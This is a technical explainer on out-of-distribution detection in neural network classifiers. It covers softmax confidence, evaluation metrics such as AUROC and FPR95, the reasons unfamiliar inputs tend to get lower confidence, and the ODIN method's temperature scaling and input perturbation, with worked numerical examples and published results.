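# Softmax confidence and logit-based scores for out-of-distribution detection

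## What are logits, softmax confidence and out-of-distribution inputs?

An image classifier sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes. Nearly all current ones are neural networks. To train one, developers collect labelled pictures of, say, cats, dogs and trucks, and an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers (its weights) until its outputs match the labels. The trained network then gives one of those three answers for any picture, even one of a teapot. Out-of-distribution detection is the task of identifying inputs that differ from the training examples, such as the teapot picture. One family of methods does this with little extra computation by turning numbers the classifier already computes into a score of how familiar the input is.

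The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier whose users upload selfies. Without an added check, the classifier labels each face as one of its foods. The stakes are higher in a self-driving car, where the check should hand control back to the driver when the scene is unlike anything in the training data.

### From a picture to a class

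The first layer of a neural network computes a list of numbers from the pixel values of an image, and each later layer computes a new list from the one before it. The last list before the output layer contains the penultimate activations, also called features. These numbers carry more information about what is in the picture than about individual pixels.

The output layer has one set of weights for each class, which it uses to compute a number called the logit. To get the logit for "cat", it multiplies each activation by the matching cat weight, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias. Suppose a picture gives the activations (3, 0, 2), the cat weights are (2, −1, 1.5) and the bias is zero. The logit for "cat" is then 2×3 − 1×0 + 1.5×2 = 9. Real networks have hundreds or thousands of activations, but the arithmetic is the same. For all classes at once, the formula is $z = Wh + b$,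 where $h$ is the vector of activations, $W$ the table of weights, $b$ the biases and $z$ the logits. A logit can be positive or negative, and the class with the largest one is the predicted class.

Logits have no fixed scale, so classifiers usually pass them through the softmax function, which turns them into probabilities. For $K$ classes, the probability of class $i$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

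Exponentiating makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum makes the terms add up to one. The largest logit always gets the largest probability, so the predicted class stays the same. A class whose logit is 1 higher than another's is 2.7 times as probable, and a class whose logit is 7 higher is about 1,100 times as probable. The probability of the predicted class is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), and people commonly read it as the classifier's confidence.

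Softmax cannot answer "none of these", because it divides by a sum over the known classes only, which makes their probabilities add up to one. *Classification-Reconstruction Learning for Open-Set Recognition* (2018) makes this assumption explicit by writing the softmax output as the probability of a class *given that* the input belongs to one of the known classes. If the input is a teapot and teapots are not a known class, that condition is false, but the formula still returns a probability for each class. *Open Set Wireless Signal Classification* (2023), which deals with radio signals, argues that forcing the outputs to add up to one makes sense only if the list of classes is exhaustive.

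If the network gave a teapot a probability of one third for each class, the output would at least indicate uncertainty. Training gives no reason to expect this, since the training data contained no teapots. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports that when a network trained to recognise handwritten digits was fed random noise, the probability of the predicted digit averaged 91%.

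### What counts as unfamiliar

An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. This definition is loose, because any two batches of photographs differ in some way. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark that many later papers use, gives a stricter definition, in which nearly all of the OOD probability has to lie in a region where the ID distribution has practically none. Its example is a picture of a car given to an animal classifier.

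Distributions can differ in two ways that call for opposite responses. Semantic shift means that a new kind of object appears, like the car among the animals. The classifier cannot label it correctly because the correct label is not one of its classes. Under covariate shift, a known kind of object looks different. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that has learned dogs from photographs and then receives drawings of dogs. Ideally, the classifier would still label these correctly, since the correct label is one of its classes.

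Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag the drawing. Zhang and colleagues count a blurry picture of a dog as ID because they think the classifier should recognise it as a dog. Valdenegro-Toro defines ID more narrowly, so that even a breed missing from the training pictures is OOD. Yang and colleagues report that mainstream work aims to detect only new classes, but they allow for exceptions such as medical imaging, where a cautious system might refuse every image that departs from its training data. The choice depends on how serious a wrong answer would be. Most benchmarks follow the mainstream and count an input as OOD only if it belongs to no training class.

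The definition of OOD has to change again for models such as CLIP, which learned from a vast number of captioned images and can sort pictures into any classes a user types in. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) defines an input to these models as OOD if it belongs to none of the classes the user has named, whatever the training data contained. A teapot can therefore be OOD even if the model saw many teapots in training.

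Out-of-distribution inputs are called near-OOD if they resemble the training classes and far-OOD if they plainly do not. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, has classes for automobiles and trucks, but neither includes pickup trucks (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). A pickup truck is therefore near-OOD for a CIFAR-10 classifier, while a close-up of a house number is far-OOD. *COOkeD* (Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues, 2025) describes the difference in terms of the two kinds of shift: near-OOD pictures differ from the training data only in their classes, while far-OOD pictures also differ in general appearance, which gives a detector more differences to use.

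The distinction between near-OOD and far-OOD inputs is less clear for classifiers with very many classes. Zhang and colleagues found it hard to decide which images are "near" a thousand diverse classes, so in that case they sorted the OOD datasets by how well existing detectors performed on them. Near-OOD inputs on that benchmark are therefore harder to detect partly by definition.

### The datasets

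Most experiments in this field train a classifier on one public image dataset and take unfamiliar inputs from another, and the same few datasets appear often.

- CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour pictures, only 32 pixels square, in ten classes such as airplane, cat, frog and ship.
- CIFAR-100 has the same number of pictures in the same format, spread over 100 classes that include wolf, mushroom and the pickup truck.
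- ImageNet-1K has more than 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes, among them "sea snake", "sandwich" and "vase"; it became a standard through the annual competition that Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, describe.
- SVHN (Street View House Numbers) holds over 600,000 small pictures of digits, which its makers cropped from Google Street View.
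- Textures, in full the Describable Textures Dataset of Cimpoi, Maji and colleagues (2014), holds 5,640 pictures of surfaces and patterns under 47 descriptive terms.

Images from a different dataset can still belong to the same classes. When Zhang and colleagues prepared Tiny ImageNet, another set of small pictures, as OOD data for CIFAR-10, they had to remove 1,203 images because of overlap with CIFAR. The ID data can also have errors. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) points out that OOD research treats ImageNet's validation labels as clean, while separate work documents how often they are wrong.

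### Scores, thresholds and measures of success

A detector consists of a score and a threshold. The score $S(x)$ assigns a number to each input $x$, and the detector accepts the input if that number reaches the threshold and flags it otherwise. In this report, a higher score means a more familiar input, though some papers use the opposite convention. The simplest example is the MSP, which is the largest softmax probability. A detector using it might flag inputs whose MSP is below 0.9. If the system then withholds the classifier's answer, it abstains. Choosing the threshold is a separate problem from choosing the score, and a harder one.

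Post-hoc methods compute such a score from a trained classifier without retraining it. Yang and colleagues observe that retraining a large network can cost too much. A post-hoc score avoids that expense and leaves the network and its accuracy unchanged. *TriScore* (2026), a recent detector, describes the usual setting, in which the classifier's weights are frozen, its logits are available, and the developer has some ID data for calibration but no examples of the OOD inputs to come.

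Researchers use the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to compare scores without choosing a threshold. The curve plots the share of ID inputs accepted against the share of OOD inputs accepted as the threshold moves from high to low. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen ID input scores above a randomly chosen OOD input. For example, suppose three ID inputs score 0.99, 0.90 and 0.60, and three OOD inputs score 0.95, 0.50 and 0.40. The ID input at 0.99 scores above all three OOD inputs, and the ones at 0.90 and 0.60 each score above two. The ID input therefore scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, which gives an AUROC of about 78%. Random scores would give 50% on average, and a perfect ranking gives 100%.

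FPR95, the false positive rate at 95%, is the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. A lower FPR95 is better. Some benchmarks swap the roles of ID and OOD. With only three ID inputs, accepting 95% means accepting all of them, so the threshold has to drop to 0.60. At that threshold, the detector also accepts one of the three OOD inputs, so the FPR95 is 33%.

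Unlike the previous two figures, the AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, depends on how common OOD inputs are. With ID as the class to be found, precision is the share of accepted inputs that are ID, and recall is the share of ID inputs that the detector accepts. As the threshold is lowered on the same six scores, the precision is 1 when the first ID input is accepted, 2/3 at the second and 3/4 at the third. The average of these, a common way to compute the area, is 81%. If OOD inputs were ten times as common, with ten copies of each OOD score, the AUROC would still be 78%, but the AUPR would fall to 47% because many more of the accepted inputs would be OOD. Hendrycks and Gimpel report the AUPR alongside the AUROC for this reason. They report it once with ID and once with OOD as the class to be found, since the two versions give different numbers. On the original six scores,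 the second version is 87%.

Each of these figures describes a score on one pair of datasets, and some pairs are easy. With CIFAR-10 as ID and SVHN as OOD, *Variational Filtering for Bayesian Last Layers with an Independent Binary Probit Surrogate* (2026) reports an FPR95 of 0.8% for its own method and about 3% for an ordinary linear classifier. Both use the MSP as the score and features from a large pretrained vision network. Under those conditions, telling house numbers from animals and vehicles is nearly a solved problem, but that is little evidence of how well either method would detect pickup trucks, which look much more like the vehicles in CIFAR-10.

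### Three inputs

An invented example shows how the MSP can fail. A classifier has three classes: cat, dog and truck. Input A is a clear photograph of a cat. Input B is a close-up of striped cloth, which belongs to none of the classes. Input C is another photograph of a cat, curled up with its face hidden, so that it could pass for a small dog.

| Input | Logits (cat, dog, truck) | Softmax probabilities | MSP |
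|---|---|---|---|
| A, clear cat (familiar) | 9, 2, 1 | 0.999, 0.001, 0.000 | 0.999 |
| B, striped cloth (unfamiliar) | 4, −3, −4 | 0.999, 0.001, 0.000 | 0.999 |
| C, curled-up cat (familiar) | 8, 7.8, 1 | 0.55, 0.45, 0.001 | 0.55 |

For A the exponentials are about 8,103, 7.4 and 2.7, so the probability of "cat" is 8,103 out of 8,113, or about 0.999. For B they are about 54.6, 0.05 and 0.02, all far smaller, yet the probability of "cat" is again about 0.999. For C the first two exponentials are about 2,981 and 2,441, so the probability is divided almost evenly between "cat" and "dog".

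With a threshold of 0.9, the detector accepts the cloth (B, at 0.999) as a cat and rejects a real cat (C, at 0.55). Changing the threshold does not help, because any value low enough to accept C also accepts B. The classifier has never learned to recognize cloth, yet it is as confident about B as about the clearest photograph of a cat.

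## Why does the largest softmax probability separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs at all?

The striped cloth failure is invented. On real datasets, the MSP usually ranks familiar inputs above unfamiliar ones, but its reliability varies a great deal. Thresholding the softmax probability is an old idea. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) reported that it helped somewhat with rejecting unknown objects but did not solve the problem of "fooling images", which look meaningless to people but still get a confident label. A year later, Hendrycks and Gimpel turned the idea into a repeatable test, which became the field's standard task.

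In error detection, all the inputs are familiar, and the score should rank the ones the classifier labels correctly above the ones it gets wrong. Hendrycks and Gimpel used the maximum softmax probability (MSP) of an ordinary trained classifier for both this task and OOD detection, and left open whether a working system should combine the two. They asked later researchers to compare any new method with the MSP of the same classifier, and *VOLTA* (2026) still calls the MSP the most widely used baseline.

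### The 2016 experiments

The image classifiers were trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or MNIST, a set of 70,000 small grey pictures of handwritten digits. Their unfamiliar inputs were photographs of scenes, handwritten characters, letters in printed typefaces, or random noise. One text classifier sorted film reviews into positive and negative. Another sorted newsgroup posts by topic, and Hendrycks and Gimpel withheld five of the twenty topics from its training as OOD data. A third was trained to label each word of *Wall Street Journal* articles with its part of speech, then tested on tweets and weblogs. A speech network was trained to recognise the sounds in English recordings, and its unfamiliar inputs were the same kind of recording with background noise, or Chinese speech.

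| Training data | Unfamiliar inputs | Mean MSP of unfamiliar inputs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Scenes | 72% | 95% |
| CIFAR-100 | Scenes | 56% | 91% |
| Handwritten digits | Uniform noise | 83% | 99% |
| Handwritten digits | Handwritten characters | 86% | 96% |
| Handwritten digits | Gaussian noise | 91% | 90% |
| Handwritten digits | Typeface letters | 92% | 85% |
| Film reviews | Product reviews | 62% | 95% |
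| 15 newsgroup topics | 5 withheld topics | 65% | 75% |
| Newswire | Tweets | 81% | 80% |
| Newswire | Weblogs | 93% | 61% |
| English speech | English with street noise | 52% | 100% |
| English speech | Chinese speech | 64% | 85% |

For error detection, the AUROC was 97% on the digits, 93% on CIFAR-10, 87% on CIFAR-100 and 82% on film reviews. The wrong answers were often confident, with an average MSP of 80% on CIFAR-10.

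The MSP is a poor measure of confidence, as its mean of 91% for Gaussian noise shows. But the AUROC for that noise was still 90%, because most real digits got an even higher probability. The mean MSP of unfamiliar inputs is hard to interpret without knowing the MSPs of familiar ones. For scenes given to the CIFAR-100 classifier, the mean is only 56%, yet the AUROC is almost the same. The mean does matter within a single classifier, as in the four rows for digits, where the AUROC falls each time the mean MSP rises.

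The lowest figures in the table are for unfamiliar inputs that closely resemble the training data. Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that weblogs are closer in style to newswire than tweets are, and weblogs are much harder to detect. The five withheld newsgroup topics come from the same collection as the other fifteen. But how similar inputs seem to a person only roughly predicts how hard they are to detect. Handwritten characters look far more like handwritten digits than Gaussian noise does, yet they are easier to detect. When Hendrycks and Gimpel withheld topics from two collections of Reuters news stories, the AUROCs were 92% and 95%, well above the newsgroup figure.

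The speech experiments suggest that the MSP responds to how much an input disrupts classification. For the network in the table, background noise more than doubled the errors, and the AUROC was at least 98% for every kind of noise. Noise barely affected the accuracy of a second speech network, which had an error rate of 29.7% on the clean test recordings and 30.4% on the distorted ones. Its AUROC ranged from 68% to 94% across the different noises. The two networks had different designs, so this is not a controlled comparison. Still, Hendrycks and Gimpel attached an extra component to the second network and trained it to tell clean recordings from artificially distorted ones, and it scored 95% or more on the same noises. The noise was therefore detectable, but the MSP detected it less reliably because the classifier made few additional errors.

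### How a ranking survives inflated probabilities

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. Calibration is separate from ranking, and the AUROC measures only ranking. It is the fraction of pairs of ID and OOD inputs in which the ID input scores higher. If $g$ is a strictly increasing function, then $g(a) > g(b)$ exactly when $a > b$, so replacing every score $s$ with $g(s)$ preserves the order of each pair and doesn't change the AUROC.

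Replacing each of the six scores from the earlier example with its tenth root changes the ID scores from 0.99, 0.90 and 0.60 to 0.999, 0.990 and 0.950, and the OOD scores from 0.95, 0.50 and 0.40 to 0.995, 0.933 and 0.912. All six scores are now above 0.9, but their order is the same, so the ID input still has the higher score in seven of the nine pairs. The FPR95 also stays at 33% if the threshold moves from 0.60 to 0.95. A developer who had fixed the threshold at 0.9 in advance would now accept all six inputs.

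Other measures do reflect the inflation, such as the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a stated probability and what happened (1 or 0). If someone read these six scores as probabilities that the input is familiar, the Brier score would worsen from 0.25 to 0.45, where zero is perfect. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) recommends reporting the two kinds of quality separately for this reason. *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation* (2026) calls the AUROC inadequate for autonomous systems that need the confidence value itself to be reliable.

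The same argument limits what recalibration can do for detection. *Beyond ECE* (2026) proves that a strictly increasing correction, applied to the finished confidence values, cannot change the AUROC. A developer who deflates the MSP in this way gets more honest numbers and exactly the same ranking. (Altering the logits before the softmax is a different matter, since it can change the order of the inputs.)

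The word "strictly" matters because a function that maps different scores to the same value creates ties, and a tie counts as half a win. Suppose a computer rounded every score above 0.94 up to 1. The ID input at 0.99 would then tie with the OOD input at 0.95, and the AUROC would drop from 78% to 72%. Rounding can also create ties in real networks. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) points out that when one logit is far above the rest, the computer stores the MSP as exactly 1, so all inputs that reach this ceiling tie.

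### Why unfamiliar inputs tend to get lower confidence

The classifier saw no unfamiliar inputs in training, so we still need to explain why it tends to give them lower maximum probabilities than familiar ones. This is most likely a side effect of how training makes the classifier confident about familiar inputs.

Most classifiers learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability given to the correct class. The loss is 0.69 when $p$ is 0.5 and 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99, but it never reaches zero, so training keeps widening the gap between the correct logit and the others. Leaving out the bias, the logit of class $i$ is

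$$z_i = \lVert w_i\rVert \, \lVert h\rVert \cos\theta_i$$

where $\lVert h\rVert$ is the length of the activation vector, $\lVert w_i\rVert$ the length of the class's weight vector and $\theta_i$ the angle between the two. Training can widen the gap by making the activations larger for the training pictures, and by turning them towards the weights of the correct class. It exerts no such pressure on pictures of teapots.

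Pearce and colleagues describe the network as a filter for the features that distinguish the training classes. An unfamiliar input will usually contain fewer of these features, which makes $h$ shorter, or contain them in odd combinations, which leaves $h$ pointing between the classes. Whether the second effect lowers the MSP depends on how the weight vectors are arranged. Pearce and colleagues show that the arrangement that minimises the loss (under some simplifying assumptions) spreads them evenly, like three spokes 120 degrees apart for three classes, and they found roughly this arrangement in trained networks. If the weight vectors also have length 1, and $h$ is equally far from every class except the predicted one, the MSP becomes

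$$\text{MSP} = \frac{1}{1 + (K-1)\,e^{-\lVert h\rVert\left(\cos\theta + \frac{1}{K-1}\right)}}$$

where $\theta$ is the angle to the predicted class. With ten classes, an activation vector of length 10 that points straight at its class gets an MSP of 0.9999. Halving the length lowers this to 0.97, and turning the shorter vector 60 degrees away from the class lowers it to 0.70.

Two experiments by Pearce and colleagues support this account. In the first, they trained a small network on three of the digits, with the output weights either frozen in various arrangements or trained as usual, and used pictures of clothing as OOD data. Accuracy was about 99.5% in every case, but the AUROC was high only when the weights were evenly spread or trained. In the second, they fed about 100 million random black-and-white patterns to a digit classifier, and the patterns that got the highest confidence contained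 recognisable traces of digits.

Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, trained a network on six CIFAR-10 classes, tested it on all ten, and counted the activations above 1. Pictures from the known classes produced about ten such activations, and pictures from the four new classes produced about six. *DAVIS* (2026) also reports larger activations for familiar inputs, and *Open-Set Recognition* (2021) found that the length of the activation vector works well as a score by itself.

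Dietterich and Guyer conclude that such scores detect the absence of familiar features, not novelty itself. If so, hiding a familiar object should make it look unfamiliar. They tested this by blurring the main object in pictures of known classes, using the largest logit as the score. The AUROC for separating these pictures from unblurred pictures of new classes fell from 67% to 54%, close to chance. They also expect a picture of a known object beside a new one to pass as familiar, because the known object supplies enough familiar features for a high score.

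In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) studied how a network's output changes as inputs become less like the training data. As they rotated digits or added noise to CIFAR-10 images, the activations in the later layers shrank, and the output came to depend mostly on the biases, which are the same for every input. The biases alone produced probabilities roughly equal to each label's frequency in the training data. For ten equally common classes, that is 10% each, which gives the lowest possible MSP. Outputs moved towards this kind of average on eight image and text datasets. However, the study tested familiar kinds of object and text under covariate shift, so it is only indirect evidence about new classes.

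### Where the explanation runs out

This is only a tendency, and Kang and colleagues report exceptions. Adversarial images, which an attacker alters slightly to mislead a classifier, produced *larger* activations than ordinary digits. Speckled noise also produced larger activations in a network that estimates age from photographs of faces. Kang and colleagues guess that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles, since it predicted higher ages as the noise increased. An unfamiliar input can produce a strong response if it contains the patterns that the network's features respond to.

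The part of the explanation that relies on length also depends on the type of network. Vision transformers, a common design for recent image models, usually normalise the activations just before the output layer. *GEODE* (2026) notes that this gives the activations nearly the same length for every input, so the MSP depends almost entirely on their direction.

The largest softmax probability can also be high for unfamiliar inputs. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that in networks built from ReLU units, which turn negative values into zero, multiplying almost any input by a large enough number drives the confidence towards 100%. The theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have an upper limit.

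Pearce and colleagues think that this runaway confidence is the smaller problem in practice. They trained a standard network on each of five small image datasets, using the other four as OOD data. The MSP reached an average AUROC of 87.7%, and a closely related score that uses all the softmax probabilities reached 88.4%. They then fitted a statistical model to the training activations and scored each input by how typical its activations were, which raised the average to 92.6%. They attribute the 4.2-point gain over the second softmax score to a flaw in the softmax, which gives high confidence to some activations unlike any seen in training and low confidence to familiar pictures that fall between two classes. They attribute the remaining 7.4 points, the shortfall from a perfect 100%, to unfamiliar inputs whose activations overlap with those of familiar ones. If their statistical model is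 a good one, as this split assumes, most of the failures arise before the output layer, and no score computed from those activations, including the MSP, can correct them.

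## What do a higher temperature and a small change to the input add?

*Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) introduced ODIN, short for "out-of-distribution detector for neural networks", an early attempt to improve on the MSP without retraining the classifier. ODIN still uses the largest softmax probability as the score, but it first alters the input slightly in the direction that makes the classifier more confident and divides the logits by a large number, the temperature. Both changes apply to every input, so they help only if they affect familiar inputs differently from unfamiliar ones.

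### The procedure

With a temperature $T$, the score of an input $x$ is

$$S(x;T) = \max_i \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature of 1 gives the ordinary MSP, while ODIN usually sets $T$ to 1000. The detector then works in four steps.

1. Run the input through the classifier and compute $S(x;T)$ from the logits.
2. Compute the gradient of $\log S$ with respect to the input. This is a list with one number for each pixel value, which gives the rate at which $\log S$ would rise if that value increased.
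3. Move every pixel value by the same small amount $\varepsilon$, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative: $$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log S(x;T)\big)$$
4. Run the changed input $\tilde{x}$ through the classifier, and accept the original input as familiar if $S(\tilde{x};T)$ exceeds a threshold.

The classifier's answer still comes from the unchanged input, so its accuracy stays the same. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a typical change of $\varepsilon = 0.0014$ is about a third of the smallest difference an ordinary image file can record. Attackers make adversarial images with the same kind of step, but they use it to lower the probability of the correct class, while ODIN raises the probability of whichever class the network predicts and so needs no label.

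### What the temperature changes

The score depends only on the gaps between the largest logit and the others. Write $\Delta_i$ for the gap to class $i$. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by its largest term gives

$$S(x;T) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_i e^{-\Delta_i/T}}$$

where the sum runs over the $K-1$ classes that the network did not predict. At $T = 1$, a gap of 3 adds 0.05 to the denominator and a gap of 12 adds only 0.000006. The MSP therefore depends almost entirely on the closest rivals, and it makes hardly any difference whether a distant class is 12 or 20 behind.

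When $T$ is much larger than the gaps, $e^{-\Delta_i/T}$ is close to $1 - \Delta_i/T$. The score is then approximately

$$S(x;T) \approx \frac{1}{K}\left(1 + \frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\bar{\Delta}}{T}\right)$$

where $\bar{\Delta}$ is the average gap. Everything else in this expression is the same for all inputs, so a very high temperature ranks inputs by their average gap, and the distant classes count as much as the close ones.

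This can reverse the order of two inputs. In the table below, A and B are the clear cat and the striped cloth from the earlier example, and the dog and the teapot are new invented inputs.

| Input | Logits (cat, dog, truck) | Gaps | Average gap | Score at T = 1 | Score at T = 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog (familiar) | 9, 12, 0 | 3, 12 | 7.5 | 0.953 | 0.3350 |
| Teapot (unfamiliar) | 2, 6, 2 | 4, 4 | 4 | 0.965 | 0.3342 |
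| A, clear cat (familiar) | 9, 2, 1 | 7, 8 | 7.5 | 0.999 | 0.3350 |
| B, striped cloth (unfamiliar) | 4, −3, −4 | 7, 8 | 7.5 | 0.999 | 0.3350 |

At $T = 1$ the teapot scores higher than the dog, because its top logit is 4 above the next one, while the dog's is only 3 above. At $T = 1000$ the dog scores higher, because its "truck" logit is far below its top logit. The scores differ by only 0.0008, but a threshold can still separate them.

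The reversal is useful only if familiar inputs have such uneven gaps, and Liang and colleagues found that they often do. In a DenseNet, a common design of image network, CIFAR-10 images had larger average gaps than OOD images. Among images with similar average gaps, the CIFAR-10 images had more uneven ones, probably because some classes look alike. A dog shares more features with a cat than with a truck, so a dog image's logit for "cat" is close to its logit for "dog", while its logit for "truck" is much lower. In contrast, one of their OOD images had a single large logit, with all the others close together.

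At a low temperature, this unevenness counts against familiar inputs. Keeping one more term of the approximation shows that the score rises with

$$\bar{\Delta} - \frac{\overline{\Delta^2}}{2T}$$

where $\overline{\Delta^2}$ is the average squared gap. For a given average gap, uneven gaps have a larger average square and so a lower score. Raising $T$ shrinks this penalty. Once it is negligible, a higher temperature has nothing left to remove, and in the DenseNet experiments the benefit levelled off above about 100.

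A temperature far below 1000 can change the order. In the example, the dog already overtakes the teapot at $T = 1.5$, with 0.881 against 0.878. *The Open-World Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for OOD Intent Classification* (2022), which studies classifiers of users' requests, gives a general argument that if two inputs have the same MSP, any temperature above 1 gives a higher score to one with uneven gaps than to one whose gaps are all equal.

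If a high temperature amounts to averaging the gaps, a detector can skip the softmax and use the average directly. Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025) do this with a method called LogitGap in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They also point out that when there are many classes, most have nothing to do with a given picture, and their logits add noise to the average because they overlap heavily between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. LogitGap can therefore average over only the classes with the largest logits. It uses at most 100 familiar examples, and artificial outliers made from them, to choose how many classes to keep.

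No temperature can separate the cat (A) from the cloth (B). Both inputs have the same gaps between logits, so the gaps still match after dividing by $T$. Their logits differ in overall level, but the softmax output doesn't depend on that level at any temperature.

### Two uses of the same knob

Developers also use temperature to calibrate a classifier's confidence, which *AOE* (2026) describes as rescaling all logits by one shared temperature. They choose the value using labelled familiar data, and it is usually not far above 1. A temperature of 1000 would ruin the calibration because, with ten classes, it would give almost every input a confidence of about 10%, including those that the classifier nearly always gets right. ODIN's score is useful for ranking inputs but should not be read as a probability.

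The best temperature for detection also varies. *Solution for OOD-CV Workshop SSB Challenge 2024 (Open-Set Recognition Track)* (2024), an entry in a contest on recognising new classes, settled on 1.1. For models like CLIP, *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection* (2025) found that the exact temperature made little difference within a certain range.

### What the change to the input adds

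For a small enough step, the effect on the score follows from a first-order expansion:

$$\log S(\tilde{x};T) \approx \log S(x;T) + \varepsilon \, \lVert \nabla_x \log S(x;T) \rVert_1$$

The last factor is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient because every pixel value moves in the direction that raises $\log S$. If an image had only two pixel values, with gradients of 3 and −2, the first would increase by $\varepsilon$ and the second would decrease by $\varepsilon$, so $\log S$ would rise by $5\varepsilon$.

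The step therefore raises the score more for inputs with larger gradients. In the DenseNet, Liang and colleagues found larger gradients for CIFAR-10 images than for most of the OOD images. More importantly, this was also true among images with the same softmax score, so the gradient adds information that the score lacks.

At a high temperature the two parts of ODIN combine neatly. Ranking by the score is nearly the same as ranking by the average gap, so the complete method ranks inputs by approximately

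$$\bar{\Delta} + \varepsilon \, \lVert \nabla_x \bar{\Delta} \rVert_1$$

The small change to the input can separate the cat from the cloth, which both have an average gap of 7.5. If the absolute gradients of that gap add up to 2,000 for the cat and 500 for the cloth, a step of $\varepsilon = 0.0014$ raises the cat's gap to 10.3 and the cloth's to 8.2. But if the cloth had the larger gradient, its gap would end up larger than the cat's. The expansion also fails for large steps, and a large $\varepsilon$ made detection worse in the experiments.

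Later work gives mixed support to the idea that familiar inputs have larger gradients. Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, found the same tendency and used the size of a gradient directly as a score. *Probing the Purview of Neural Networks via Gradient Analysis* (2023) used a different loss and the gradients of the network's weights, and found significantly larger gradients for unfamiliar inputs. Gu, Qiao and Li (2025), in *Gradient Short-Circuit*, measured gradients at the features instead of the pixels, and also show larger gradients for unfamiliar inputs (SVHN) than for familiar ones (CIFAR-10). These studies measured different quantities, so they don't refute the ODIN result, but they show that the tendency doesn't hold for gradients in general. Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *How Useful are Gradients for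 OOD Detection Really?*, argue that gradients are not what makes such methods work.

The input change also requires much more computation than the temperature. Dividing the logits by $T$ takes almost no time, but changing the input requires a backward pass to compute the gradient and then a second forward pass. Gu and colleagues measured about three times the running time and twice the memory of the MSP on a DenseNet. On an ordinary desktop computer, *A Novel Data Augmentation Technique for Out-of-Distribution Sample Detection using Compounded Corruptions* (2022) measured 3.1 milliseconds per image for ODIN and 0.7 for the MSP. The input change also requires access to the network's weights, whereas the temperature needs only the logits. *AdaSCALE* (2025) still perturbs the input, but it changes only a few pixels and measures how far the strongest activations shift.

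### The 2017 results

Liang and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and tested them on other image collections and on random noise. They also split CIFAR-100 at random into 80 classes for training (CIFAR-80) and 20 left out of training (CIFAR-20). The table gives some of the DenseNet results.

| Training data | Unfamiliar inputs | FPR95, MSP | FPR95, ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet, cropped | 34.7% | 4.3% |
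| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 57.1% | 47.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet, cropped | 67.8% | 17.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet, shrunk | 82.2% | 44.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 95.4% | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 81.8% | 81.4% |
| CIFAR-80 | CIFAR-20 | 84.1% | 81.1% |

The first row became the best-known result, but it comes from one of the easier tests. A 32-pixel crop from a larger photograph often shows only a patch of something, while a CIFAR picture shows a whole object. Shrinking the photograph instead keeps the whole scene and makes detection much harder, as the CIFAR-100 rows show. The improvement also depended on the network. On the first test, a Wide ResNet, another common design, improved only from 38.9% to 23.4%.

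ODIN hardly helped when the unfamiliar inputs were new classes from the same dataset. For CIFAR-20, the best temperature was 1 and the best $\varepsilon$ was only 0.0002, so both parts of the method were almost switched off. Liang and colleagues illustrate the problem with an apple, which was a training class, and a red pepper, which was not. The two pictures produced similar patterns of logits, so the gaps between logits differed too little for a higher temperature to help much.

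These figures, including the 4.3%, come from detectors tuned on images from the same OOD dataset they were tested on. For each OOD dataset, the experimenters set aside 1,000 images and used them to try ten temperatures from 1 to 1000 and 21 values of $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 0.004. They kept the combination with the lowest FPR95 and tested it on the remaining images. *Towards Robust Deep Learning using Entropic Losses* (2022) calls access to OOD images during tuning unrealistic and warns that it can make results look too good.

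Liang and colleagues also tuned the settings on one OOD dataset and tested them on others. For the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, the results were often identical. The exception was tuning on cropped pictures from LSUN, a collection of scenes, for which the best $\varepsilon$ was zero. Those settings raised the FPR95 from 4.3% to 6.6% on cropped TinyImageNet and from 7.5% to 14.9% on the shrunk version.

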